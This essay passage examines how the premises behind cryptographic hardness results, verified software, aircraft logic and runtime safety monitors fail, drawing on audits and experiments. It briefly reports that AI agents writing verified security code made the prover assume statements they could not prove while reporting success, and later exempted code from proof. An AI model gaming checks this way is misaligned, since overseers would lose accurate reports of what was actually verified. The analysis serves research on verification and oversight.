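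Everyday encryption didn't depend on these hypotheses, because a gap between n and n² is too small to protect a secret. If honest users do a billion steps, which takes one computer a second, the attacker needs 10¹⁸ steps, which a million such computers can do in about 17 minutes. But researchers have designed fine-grained cryptography for such small gaps, and *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) mentions proofs of work and public-key encryption among the proposals.

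The people who used the hypotheses knew they were guesses. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains Bill Gasarch's notes, written about two years earlier, on why he believed them. Many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, and the rest was his opinion. He had an additional reason, which he found more compelling, to believe the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP: a fast method for one problem would give fast methods for a vast class of others. By contrast, he knew of only 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM.

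To make the assumptions safer, Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) had based the results in *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* partly on versions of 3SUM and shortest paths with real numbers instead of integers. The new algorithm refuted those versions too, through a reduction given in the same paper. Weaker assumptions are safer in principle, but the way these were weaker made no difference to the attack.

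Alman and Vassilevska Williams explained why refuting another assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, might require other techniques. The hypothesis concerns how long it takes to find out whether a logical formula can be true. About three weeks later, OpenAI refuted both it and the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He noted that the consequences researchers had drawn from the two hypotheses may still be true. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another assumption. Fortnow had written in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody was likely to disprove assumptions such as the strong hypothesis in the near future, and he may well have been right, since the refutation came ten years later.

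Gasarch counts four favourite assumptions, of which three turned out false and one, the Unique Games Conjecture, is now a theorem. Four cases are too few to show how often assumptions fail in general, but they do show that the lack of a refutation can be weak evidence for an assumption. Failed attempts to refute an assumption are good evidence only if they were varied enough to have found a refutation if one existed. The new 3SUM algorithm builds on methods that Arnold Schönhage and Don Coppersmith published in 1981 and 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success. As with SIKE, an essential ingredient had been published decades earlier, and many experts had failed to connect it with the problem.

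A cryptographic assumption's record of 30 years without a refutation shows only what human mathematicians could find in their spare hours, and thousands of AI agents may now find refutations that they missed. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *Every call* (2026) that it would be "*astonishing* good luck" if all current cryptographic protocols came through unharmed.

### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

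Long before these refutations, Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes questioned the value of such proofs. Their paper "Another Look at 'Provable Security'" (2004) argued that the word "proof" misleads people outside the field into thinking that nobody can break the system. They preferred the term "reductionist argument". They complained that cryptographers proved loose reductions and then chose key sizes as if the reductions were tight. They also pointed to mistakes, such as a gap that Victor Shoup found in 2001 in the proof for OAEP, a widely used way to prepare messages for RSA encryption. Other researchers repaired the proof, but the new reduction was looser.

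Goldreich replied in "On Post-Modern Cryptography" (2006). He thought that Koblitz and Menezes had confused the misuse of rigorous analysis with a fault in the analysis itself. In his view, the remedy for a mistaken proof or an overstated theorem is to correct it, not to rely on intuition instead. He also disagreed with them about random oracles. Koblitz and Menezes found the 1998 counterexample too artificial to worry about, whereas Goldreich regarded a proof with a random oracle as a sanity check at most.

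Goldreich has the stronger argument about method. Without a proof, SIKE would still have been insecure, and attackers would have had less idea of where to look. Shoup could find the gap in the OAEP proof only because there was a proof to read. But Koblitz and Menezes asked what a customer may conclude from the word "proved", and the later failures support them. A customer who read in 2016 that the WPA2 handshake had been proved secure would have expected private messages, which the theorem didn't guarantee.

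### How cryptographers choose assumptions

In 2003, Moni Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how easily someone could show that they are false. Ideally, a person who relies on an assumption can publish a random challenge that anyone who refutes the assumption can solve, with a solution that everybody can check quickly. The assumption that large numbers are hard to factor passes this test, because the challenge can be the product of two large primes, and anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. SIKE's assumption also passed, as Microsoft's prize showed. A "knowledge assumption", which states that any program that produces a certain kind of number must have used a certain secret to do so, does not pass. Refuting it would require showing that there is no way to extract the secret from some program, which a short answer to a challenge cannot do.

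Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai added in 2016 that a good assumption should not refer to the scheme it supports. Otherwise a cryptographer can assume that the scheme is secure and "prove" it in one line. Assumptions invented for a single scheme come close to this, and few people besides the scheme's users have a reason to study them. SIKE's assumption was simple enough to state on its own, but it included the extra points only because the protocol had to publish them.

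Public contests give experts a reason to attack each other's assumptions. In 1997, NIST invited designs for a new encryption standard, and fifteen teams competed. The winner, now called AES, is still the most widely used cipher. NIST's post-quantum contest began in 2016 and accepted 69 candidates for its first round. SIKE and the signature scheme Rainbow both failed before becoming standards. Rainbow had reached the final round when Ward Beullens broke its smallest version in early 2022, in a weekend on a laptop.

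But a scheme that wins a contest can still be broken by a later discovery. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST chose lattices with extra algebraic structure because they allow smaller keys. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson recalls asking in 2022 why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a problem less likely to have a clever solution, and says he never got an answer that made full sense to him.

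On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by AI, that exploits this structure. For a lattice with a fixed number of structured parts, each of size n, the attack time grows roughly like n^(log n), much more slowly than experts had expected. The standards are safe from this attack for now because they use sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024, and the attack becomes efficient only at extremely large sizes (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by independent cryptographers, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest version of either standard. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation, and even they are far out of practical reach. The assumption hasn't failed for the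 keys in use, but one reason to trust it, that the structure doesn't help an attacker, has become much weaker.

CIRG recommends that NIST standardise more schemes with different mathematical foundations, even if they are less efficient. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different assumptions, and systems that let engineers quickly replace a failed scheme. It asks AI companies to report what they tried and failed to break and how much effort they spent, which would considerably improve the evidence. Cryptographers rarely publish failed attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether an assumption has survived many serious attempts or hardly any.

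Five days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

Failures like these can't show how often security proofs fail. SIKE and OCB2 are famous because somebody broke them, and nobody publishes a paper just because a proof has held up. Calculating a failure rate requires a list of schemes made before anyone knew which would fail. Daniel J. Bernstein used the 69 candidates in NIST's contest as such a list in 2023. About half had fallen short of their security goals by then, as had more than a third of those NIST had selected for the second round. These figures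 count only published attacks, and they concern new designs, not schemes that have been in use for decades. Nobody has a comparable list for the assumptions in safety proofs about AI systems.

### What carries over to world models

Anyone with a computer can try to break a hardness assumption from its published formula, and others can confirm a successful attack in minutes. A candidate that fails during a contest harms nobody, because nobody depends on it yet. By contrast, only people with access to a warehouse floor can test the premise that a robot can brake on it at 2 m/s², and they may discover that the premise is false when the robot hits someone.

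A hardness assumption is a mathematical claim, so if it is true today it will be true next year. Every failed attack adds to the evidence for it, though perhaps not by much. A contest could also find errors in a model of a warehouse, but surviving the contest would count for less than it does in cryptography, because the warehouse floor can change overnight.

Naor's test still helps sort premises. The claim about braking is falsifiable in practice, because one measured stop on a wet floor can refute it. The claim that a world model errs less than once in a hundred million steps is falsifiable in principle, but a test long enough to support it would take years. Bengio's assumption that at least one candidate theory is correct is the hardest to falsify, because no finite set of observations could refute it if the candidates include programs of any length.

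Goldwasser and Kalai's rule applies almost unchanged to safety proofs about AI systems. An engineer who takes "workers keep out of the robot's way" as an axiom has assumed most of what the proof should establish. A premise such as "nobody in the aisles moves faster than 2 m/s" doesn't mention the robot, and other projects could use and test it too. If many companies shared a library of such premises, one company could offer a reward for any recorded violation, as Microsoft did for SIKE. Video of a worker running at 3 m/s would be as easy to check as a factored number. For the firewall in ARIA's programme, a contest could work nearly as well as in cryptography, because strangers can attack the software from their own computers.

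CIRG's advice to combine different foundations also applies in engineering. A robot could have brakes that need a dry floor and a soft bumper that limits the force of a collision on any floor. Mopping the floor would then defeat only the brakes. But the premises must differ enough that the same failure doesn't break both. A second braking system that uses the same wheels would add little on a wet floor, just as the hypotheses about real numbers gave no protection once an algorithm had refuted the ones about integers.

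## How assumptions have failed in verified software and deployed machines

Programmers can audit a program that has a machine-checked proof by searching for inputs that make it fail and tracing each failure to a false premise or a property that nobody had specified. Several groups have done this since 2011, most recently with programs that AI agents wrote and verified.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

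Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that it can keep working when one crashes. The servers exchange messages according to a protocol that is hard to implement correctly. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar provides a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, which means that nobody sees the effect of an event without being able to see its cause.

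The auditors found 16 bugs. They read the code and the specifications and listed what the developers seemed to have assumed. They also duplicated and reordered network packets, made disk operations fail, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

| Where the bug was | Number | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Code joining the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi discarded its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
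| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

One of the Chapar bugs fits the K, S ⊢ R scheme closely. The domain knowledge K was that every message between servers arrives exactly once. The specification S was that a server applies an update as soon as it has applied all the earlier updates that the new one depends on. K and S together imply the requirement R, causal consistency.

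Suppose Alice stores "NA" under one name and then replaces it with "Request". Bob reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name. Carol uses a third server, which has received all three updates. Chapar's servers sent updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose a packet or deliver it twice, and a second copy of Alice's first update now reaches Carol's server. The server confirms that it has everything this update depends on and applies the update again, replacing "Request" with "NA". Carol then reads "Reply" and "NA", so she sees the reply without the request it answers.

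Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency is guaranteed if the network behaves as their model requires. This is true, as is the claim that the warehouse robot stops in time if the floor is dry. Their suggested fixes included no longer using UDP, which would make K true, and modelling more of UDP's behaviour, which would replace K with a weaker premise.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code to disable the feature that recognises repeated requests. The altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't regard this as a bug, because they understood the property they had set out to prove as allowing repetition. Most applications that use such a library expect it to prevent repetition, so the specification was inadequate for them. The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar, which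 checked that a post was not empty just after establishing that it said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

The tool bugs could have led IronFleet's users to believe that incorrect programs had been verified. Its download package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The build tool read the first message in the output, which reported no errors, and ignored the next one, which reported the crash. It then accepted every program, even one that asserted a plain falsehood. None of the tool bugs were in the core of the verifier, which does the reasoning.

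Nobody found a bug in the verified protocols in eight months. For comparison, the auditors sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The auditors warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were small research prototypes. But they offer a plausible reason for the absence of protocol bugs: a verified component can violate its proved property only if the programmers make two matching mistakes, one in the code and one in the specification or the verifier.

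The files that contained the 16 bugs typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. The tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for those parts detect 13 of the bugs, so many of the false assumptions were easy to find once somebody looked for them. Specifications are harder to test this way. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the audit, mentions a verified file system, FSCQ, whose specification of one operation didn't match what some users expected.

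### A compiler and a kernel

Six years earlier, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) had reported a similar audit of compilers, which translate source code into machine code. The researchers wrote a program called Csmith that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

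CompCert is a compiler whose developers have proved that its translation preserves the meaning of the source code. The proof didn't cover the front end, which reads the source code, and six bugs there made CompCert compile programs incorrectly. In one case, it concluded that −1 was larger than a number that was either 0 or 1. A compiler can make this mistake by treating the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into a huge positive number.

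Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, a number too large for the 16 bits available. The developers had left this limit out of the model because they assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject any number that was too large, and it did.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no bugs in its verified middle part. All the other compilers they tested had bugs in that part. Partly in response to their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

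The developers of seL4 published the assumptions behind their proofs. They assume that devices with direct access to memory, such as some network cards, don't overwrite the kernel. For one part of the proof, about how the kernel uses memory, readers have to trust that the developers thought of all the necessary conditions, because the proof checker can't confirm that they did. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow, but the developers write, "We know this not to be the case."

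The main channels missing from the model involve timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory. Suppose a program T knows a secret that a program S must not learn. To send a 1, T uses enough memory to push S's data out of the cache, and to send a 0, it does nothing. S then times its own work, and a slow run means 1. Neither program has touched the other's memory, so the kernel has enforced every rule in its specification.

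Spectre, an attack published in 2018, made this much more serious because it can steal secrets from programs that aren't trying to leak them. Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start on it early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in the cache, which an attacker can use to read secrets. Spectre didn't refute seL4's theorem, which covers only the channels in the model, and the list of assumptions already included this exception. The related attack Meltdown bypassed the processor's own memory protection, so on affected chips the hardware didn't match the model, and seL4's developers had to add a defence.

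The seL4 researchers are now trying to prove that the kernel prevents timing leaks, which their earlier proofs excluded. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the kernel must either give each program its own share of a cache or clear the cache before the next program runs. It must also wait until a fixed time before switching, so that the time spent clearing doesn't reveal secrets. All the x86 and Arm processors that researchers tested lacked an instruction to clear some of the state involved. The proof has to assume that the hardware can clear this state, and software can't make that assumption true, so Sison's group worked with ETH Zürich on an open processor that has the necessary instructions. The proof is unfinished and will apply only to hardware of this kind.

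Sison describes another gap, between the kernel and the programs that run on it. seL4's C code provably does what its formal specification requires, but nobody has proved that the specification matches the English reference manual that programmers read. For example, the manual describes a call that waits until another program sends a signal. Proofs for a few such calls are almost complete.

### Verified cryptography libraries

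Firefox and Linux both use code from HACL*, a verified library of cryptographic algorithms. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who helped build the library, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications in nine years of use. More often, users found bugs in the unverified code that adapts the library to different computers. That code is about 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines generated from the verified source.

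Bhargavan also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified parts of libcrux, a newer library. Kobeissi's competing audit, *Verification Theatre* (2026, last revised in June), contradicts this and lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that caused real decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in verified specifications and proofs. One of these was an incorrect specification of multiplication that some of the proofs used as an axiom, which made those proofs unsound.

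The first nine fit the pattern of the earlier audits, but the other four show that the verified part of a project can also contain mistakes. A mistake in a specification undermines the guarantee even if the code is right. The choice of tools adds another premise. The proofs about libcrux are about a translation of its Rust code into another language, so they apply to the Rust code only if the translation is faithful. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes several ways in which the translation can differ from the original.

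### Code that AI agents wrote and verified

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression library, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. In April 2026, a programmer removed all the proofs and documentation, so that a testing agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and asked Claude to break it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105.8 million random tests found no memory errors in the verified code, though such tests mainly detect crashes and provide less evidence about whether the output is right.

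They did find two bugs elsewhere. An unverified part of lean-zip relied on the size stated in a file, so a file with an absurdly large stated size made the program run out of memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program needs to run. When a program requests n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. If n is the largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 released by then, and the proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime was correct.

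In a larger project, AI agents wrote security software, including encryption and secure messaging, in a language designed for verification. Philipp (2026) reports in *The Prover Is the Judge* that the prover verified all 49,280 statements the agents had to prove. Two serious defects still remained. One was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. Standard test data for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

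The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both computers derive their keys by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

required: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session) 
written: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session)

Here K is a shared secret, not domain knowledge, and ‖ joins the values end to end. The connection seemed to work until OpenSSH, an independently written program, received the first encrypted packet and couldn't decrypt it correctly. If both computers had run the agent's code, they would have derived the same wrong keys and decrypted each other's packets without error. For both FrodoKEM and SSH, the agents had proved only that the code was free of faults such as overflows. No premise of those proofs was false, because nobody had specified which keys were correct.

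The agents also added assumptions of their own. When one couldn't prove some statements about an early module, it inserted a command that made the prover assume them, and reported success. The human supervisor noticed and banned the practice. Later, agents marked many pieces of code as exempt from proof, which is sometimes legitimate and therefore harder to ban.

A follow-up project had AI agents build verified programs that check the answers of other reasoning tools. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker, drat-trim, follows an old programming convention and reads numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it reads −010 as −8. When "x₁₀ is false" was written as −010, drat-trim wrongly accepted a proof that it contradicts "x₈ is true".

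The project's own specifications also had mistakes. One of them, a formal account of a language used inside a verifier, failed four of six reviews by separate AI agents, although the agents' own validator reported full success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer found that two programs split the same symbol differently when reading a file, which allowed a false claim to pass as proved. Nearly all the agents, including the reviewers, used the same AI model, so they may share blind spots that none of the reviews could reveal.

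*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written specifications are too weak. It repeated an earlier experiment in which an AI model writes solutions to short programming tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of tasks, the verifier accepted 1,625 of 1,640 solutions, or 99.1 per cent. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted solutions didn't state what the result should be, and only 1.9 per cent referred to a separately defined specification. The model was not cheating, since its prompt included examples that didn't state the result either, but the 99.1 per cent figure alone would still badly mislead a reader.

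The same researchers tested a stricter system that rejects any solution without a link to a specification. Between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed tests that the system hadn't seen. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though the tests can't confirm this. For instance, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the answer isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would then pass verification.

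### The landing at Warsaw

Accident reports give similar evidence about physical machines. On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, with a stronger tailwind than the crew expected. To stop, it needed its ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forward. Deploying either in flight is dangerous. Two years earlier, all 223 people on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 died after a thrust reverser deployed in the air.

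The A320's software therefore extended the spoilers only when it had evidence that the aircraft had landed. It accepted either load on both main legs of the landing gear or wheels turning at 72 knots (133 km/h) or more. Let G mean that the aircraft is on the ground, L that both legs carry enough load, W that the wheels are turning fast enough, and E that the spoilers can extend. Then

K: G ⇔ (L or W) 
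S: E ⇔ (L or W) 
R: E ⇔ G

The sign ⇔ means "if and only if". R follows from K and S, so the spoilers are available exactly when the aircraft is on the ground.

K has two parts. The first is that if L or W is true, the aircraft is on the ground, which keeps the spoilers closed in flight. The second is that if the aircraft is on the ground, L or W is true, which makes the spoilers available when the pilots need them. At Warsaw the second part was false for nine seconds. The crew had tilted the aircraft to the right to allow for a crosswind, so the right leg touched down first, and its wheels slid on the water without turning fast enough. L and W were both false while the aircraft was on the ground. The software kept the spoilers closed, as S required, so a proof that it met S would have succeeded.

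The spoilers and thrust reversers did not deploy until the left leg touched down, 1,525 m along the 2,800 m runway. The aircraft ran off the end and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in bad weather, and named the design of the braking systems as an additional cause. Airbus later lowered the load that counts as evidence of landing. This made the second claim in K more reliable but the first somewhat less reliable, because a smaller load is weaker evidence that the aircraft is on the ground.

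AI developers have also relied on false premises about where their systems were running. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI tests assumed to be isolated were in fact connected to real systems. Unlike the water on the runway, the test environment was something people had set up themselves, so they could have checked whether it was isolated before the tests began.

### Where assumptions break, and how often

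Audits and accident reports are good evidence of where assumptions fail. The same weak points appear in projects by different people using different tools: the code that connects a verified program to its surroundings, the specification, and the model of the hardware. Part of this pattern may come from where the auditors looked. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system and the core of the verifier, so they could hardly have found many bugs there. But Csmith tested all of CompCert, and the bugs it found were also outside the verified part.

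As in cryptography, neither kind of evidence shows how often assumptions break. The sixteen bugs found in three prototypes don't show how many remain, or how likely a verified server is to fail in its first year. To estimate how often the second claim in K fails, one would need to know how many A320s landed in conditions like those at Warsaw and how many of those had a delay, including the ones that stopped safely. Philipp likewise says that the episodes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* show what happened but don't establish how often it happens.

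The counts by Vempaty and colleagues are closer to real rates because they include every solution in the experiment, good or bad. They still apply only to short exercises and particular prompts, and they depend heavily on the instructions, since the rate was 1.9 per cent in one system and 100 per cent in the stricter one.

### Checking assumptions while the machine runs

Since nobody knows how often an assumption will fail, engineers use runtime monitoring to detect failures as they happen. The makers of a driverless car state its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to drive, such as certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that such a car must keep checking whether these conditions still hold and assess how any change affects safety. Zou adds that a world model built for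 prediction often doesn't contain the operating limits, so engineers have to state them separately.

A common design, called the Simplex architecture, has three parts. The main controller drives the car and may be a neural network that nobody can verify. A simple backup controller, which engineers have verified, can only slow the car and stop it. A monitor selects which controller is in charge. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001).

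Let B be the set of situations from which the backup controller can stop the car safely. At each check, the monitor computes whether the car will still be in B at the next check, whatever the main controller does in between. If so, the main controller stays in charge. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while the car is still in B. So if the car starts in B, it can always stop safely. The design is attractive mainly because this proof has no premise about the neural network.

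Suppose the backup takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At speed v, the car needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres to stop. At 25 m/s (90 km/h) this is about 65 m, so the car can stop for any stationary obstacle when visibility is 100 m. If fog slowly reduces visibility to 60 m, the monitor has to slow the car to 24 m/s. If visibility falls to 30 m, it has to slow the car to about 16 m/s.

The proof assumes that visibility falls slowly enough for the monitor to act in time. If the car drives into dense fog at 25 m/s, visibility may fall from 100 m to 30 m almost at once. The monitor detects this immediately and the backup brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits a stationary lorry 30 m ahead at about 20 m/s. Engineers can weaken this assumption by making the car slow down whenever fog is likely, but this makes many journeys unnecessarily slow.

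The monitor must also be able to observe the violation. Fog is fairly easy to detect, but ice is much harder, because the car can measure a wheel's grip only when the wheel pushes against the road. A car rolling at a steady speed may not detect the ice until it brakes. It could test the brakes gently from time to time, or slow down whenever the temperature is near freezing. At Warsaw, the software could not directly measure whether the aircraft was on the ground. It relied on load and wheel speed, and both were misleading at the same time. A monitor that relies on a single sensor, as software on the Boeing 737 MAX did, is even weaker.

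The backup controller also depends on assumptions. It uses the same tyres as the main controller, so both fail on ice. It also assumes that it can reach a safe state. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to stopping is refusing to answer, which is safe only if nobody urgently needs the answer.

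Monitors can also supply some of the numbers that audits and accident reports lack. If every car in a fleet records when it leaves its stated operating conditions, the makers can count the violations, including the many that did no harm, and divide by the hours driven. They can then compare the result with the error rate assumed in their proof. The record will be complete for conditions that the cars can measure, such as speed, but much less complete for conditions that are harder to measure, such as ice.

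## Experiments on whether people and AI models can write and check assumptions

Monitors and proofs cover only the conditions and specifications that somebody has written down. Most proposals therefore rely on a person to read the formal text and confirm that it means what people intended, as in the human-audited levels of world model that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Few researchers have tested whether people can do this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, a family of languages for stating what must happen and when. None had tested the specifications on anyone except their authors.

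### Judging the rules of a game

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The test used a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home without meeting any of the red players, who never move. Participants saw a starting position and a set of rules for blue's movements, written in signal temporal logic. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey the rules. Each person judged 30 cases and earned 67 cents for every correct answer.

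The average score was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33 per cent. But half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent, which is better than the average.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they also usually approved specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found one winning plan instead of considering every plan. In a safety audit, approving rules that permit harm is more dangerous than rejecting safe ones.

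Some participants saw a case as a raw formula, others as indented English text or as a decision tree. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main explanation for their mistakes. Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly. Its correlation with score was 0.28, where 1 would mean that the more familiar person always did better. The experts were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong.

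A professional auditor might do much better than the participants did. Thirteen experts are a small sample, everyone was new to the game, and a wrong answer cost only 67 cents. But an auditor might also have to check much longer specifications. The longest one in the experiment had 49 symbols, whereas the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines.

### Misreading "until" and forgetting "always"

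In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied where such mistakes come from. Two of them had attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while explaining linear temporal logic, and apparently nobody in the audience noticed. The logic has only a few operators. G(x) means that x always holds, F(x) that x holds at some point, and X(x) that x holds at the next step. The formula x U y means that y holds at some point and that x holds until then.

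The participants were students who had taken a course in applied logic and 29 researchers who had met this logic before. When translating formulas into English, the students got 23 per cent wrong in 2021 and 24 per cent in 2022, and the researchers got 15 per cent wrong. Translating English into formulas, which is what the author of a specification does, was much harder. The students got 47 per cent wrong in both years, and the researchers got 28 per cent wrong.

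People often misread short formulas with U. Suppose a proof that the warehouse robot delivers its parcel includes the premise

Blocked U Clear.

This formula requires the aisle to become clear at some point, so it is false if somebody leaves a pallet there for good. A reader who misses that requirement sees only a truism, that the aisle stays blocked until it is clear. About half of the 2021 students overlooked this part of the meaning of U, and so did two of the researchers. An auditor who made the same mistake would unknowingly approve the assumption that the aisle will eventually clear.

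When people wrote formulas, the most common error was to leave out "always". An engineer might write "if someone is in the way, the robot stands still" as

InTheWay → Still.

Without a G in front, the formula applies only to the first step, so the robot can drive into people from the second step onwards and still satisfy the specification.

Other participants added an operator they didn't need. Several wrote G(Red) U (not Red), apparently to describe a red light that stays on and later goes off. But once G(Red) is true, the light never goes off. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, which isn't quite right. By the usual definition, x U y holds if y is true at the start, so the formula is true exactly when the light is off at the start.

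### Four checks on a sorting specification

Software can find some of these faults without understanding what the author wanted. Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this specification for the output list b:

b[i] ≤ b[j] whenever i < j.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "The output must be in ascending order" because it omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, which any person would take for granted.

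One check is to search for a contradiction. A solver looks for an input and an output that satisfy the specification, and finds the input 3, 1, 2 with the output 1, 2, 3. The specification passes because its fault is being too weak. This check can catch specifications that are too strict. If the author had required the output to contain the same items as the input but had written < instead of ≤, the input 2, 2 would have no acceptable output. The solver would have to look specifically for such inputs, since 3, 1, 2 would still work.

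The conditions on the input can also contain a contradiction. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, wrote a demonstration specification that scored 100 per cent on every test of its outputs but accepted none of the inputs it was supposed to cover. Any proof that a program meets such a specification is vacuous.

Another check is to see whether a trivial program passes. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets the sorting specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. If the author then requires the output to have the same length as the input, a program that returns only zeros passes. Also requiring the same values to appear in both lists rules out both programs, but the specification is still wrong, because it allows the output 1, 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3.

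Mutation testing looks for weak specifications by introducing a small error into a correct program and running the verifier again. For example, suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. An altered program that drops the last item, turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, still passes, so the specification is too weak to catch this error. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) automates the method for Dafny with 40 kinds of alteration. Amaral applied it to 794 programs, examined some of the alterations that the verifier had missed, and found five weak specifications.

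An altered program that passes may still be correct. For example, a sorting program that swaps two equal numbers gives the same output as one that leaves them alone. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes a tool that therefore also searches for an input on which the original and altered programs give different outputs. Even if it finds one, somebody may have to decide whether the difference matters. If the task is to find a position of the largest number in the list 5, 5, both positions are correct.

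The remaining check is to show the user a concrete case that candidate specifications treat differently. The table uses the input 3, 1, 3 and four versions of the sorting specification, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Output | In order | Also the same length | Also the same values | Also the same number of each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
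| 0, 0, 0 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 1, 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 1, 3, 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The software can show a user the result 1, 1, 3 and let them accept or reject it. A user who rejects it has ruled out three of the four versions without reading a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies this idea to temporal logic, and its method can limit the cases to ones that are feasible in a given environment. After their experiment, Siu and colleagues suggested letting people choose between specifications and showing them example plans alongside the rules.

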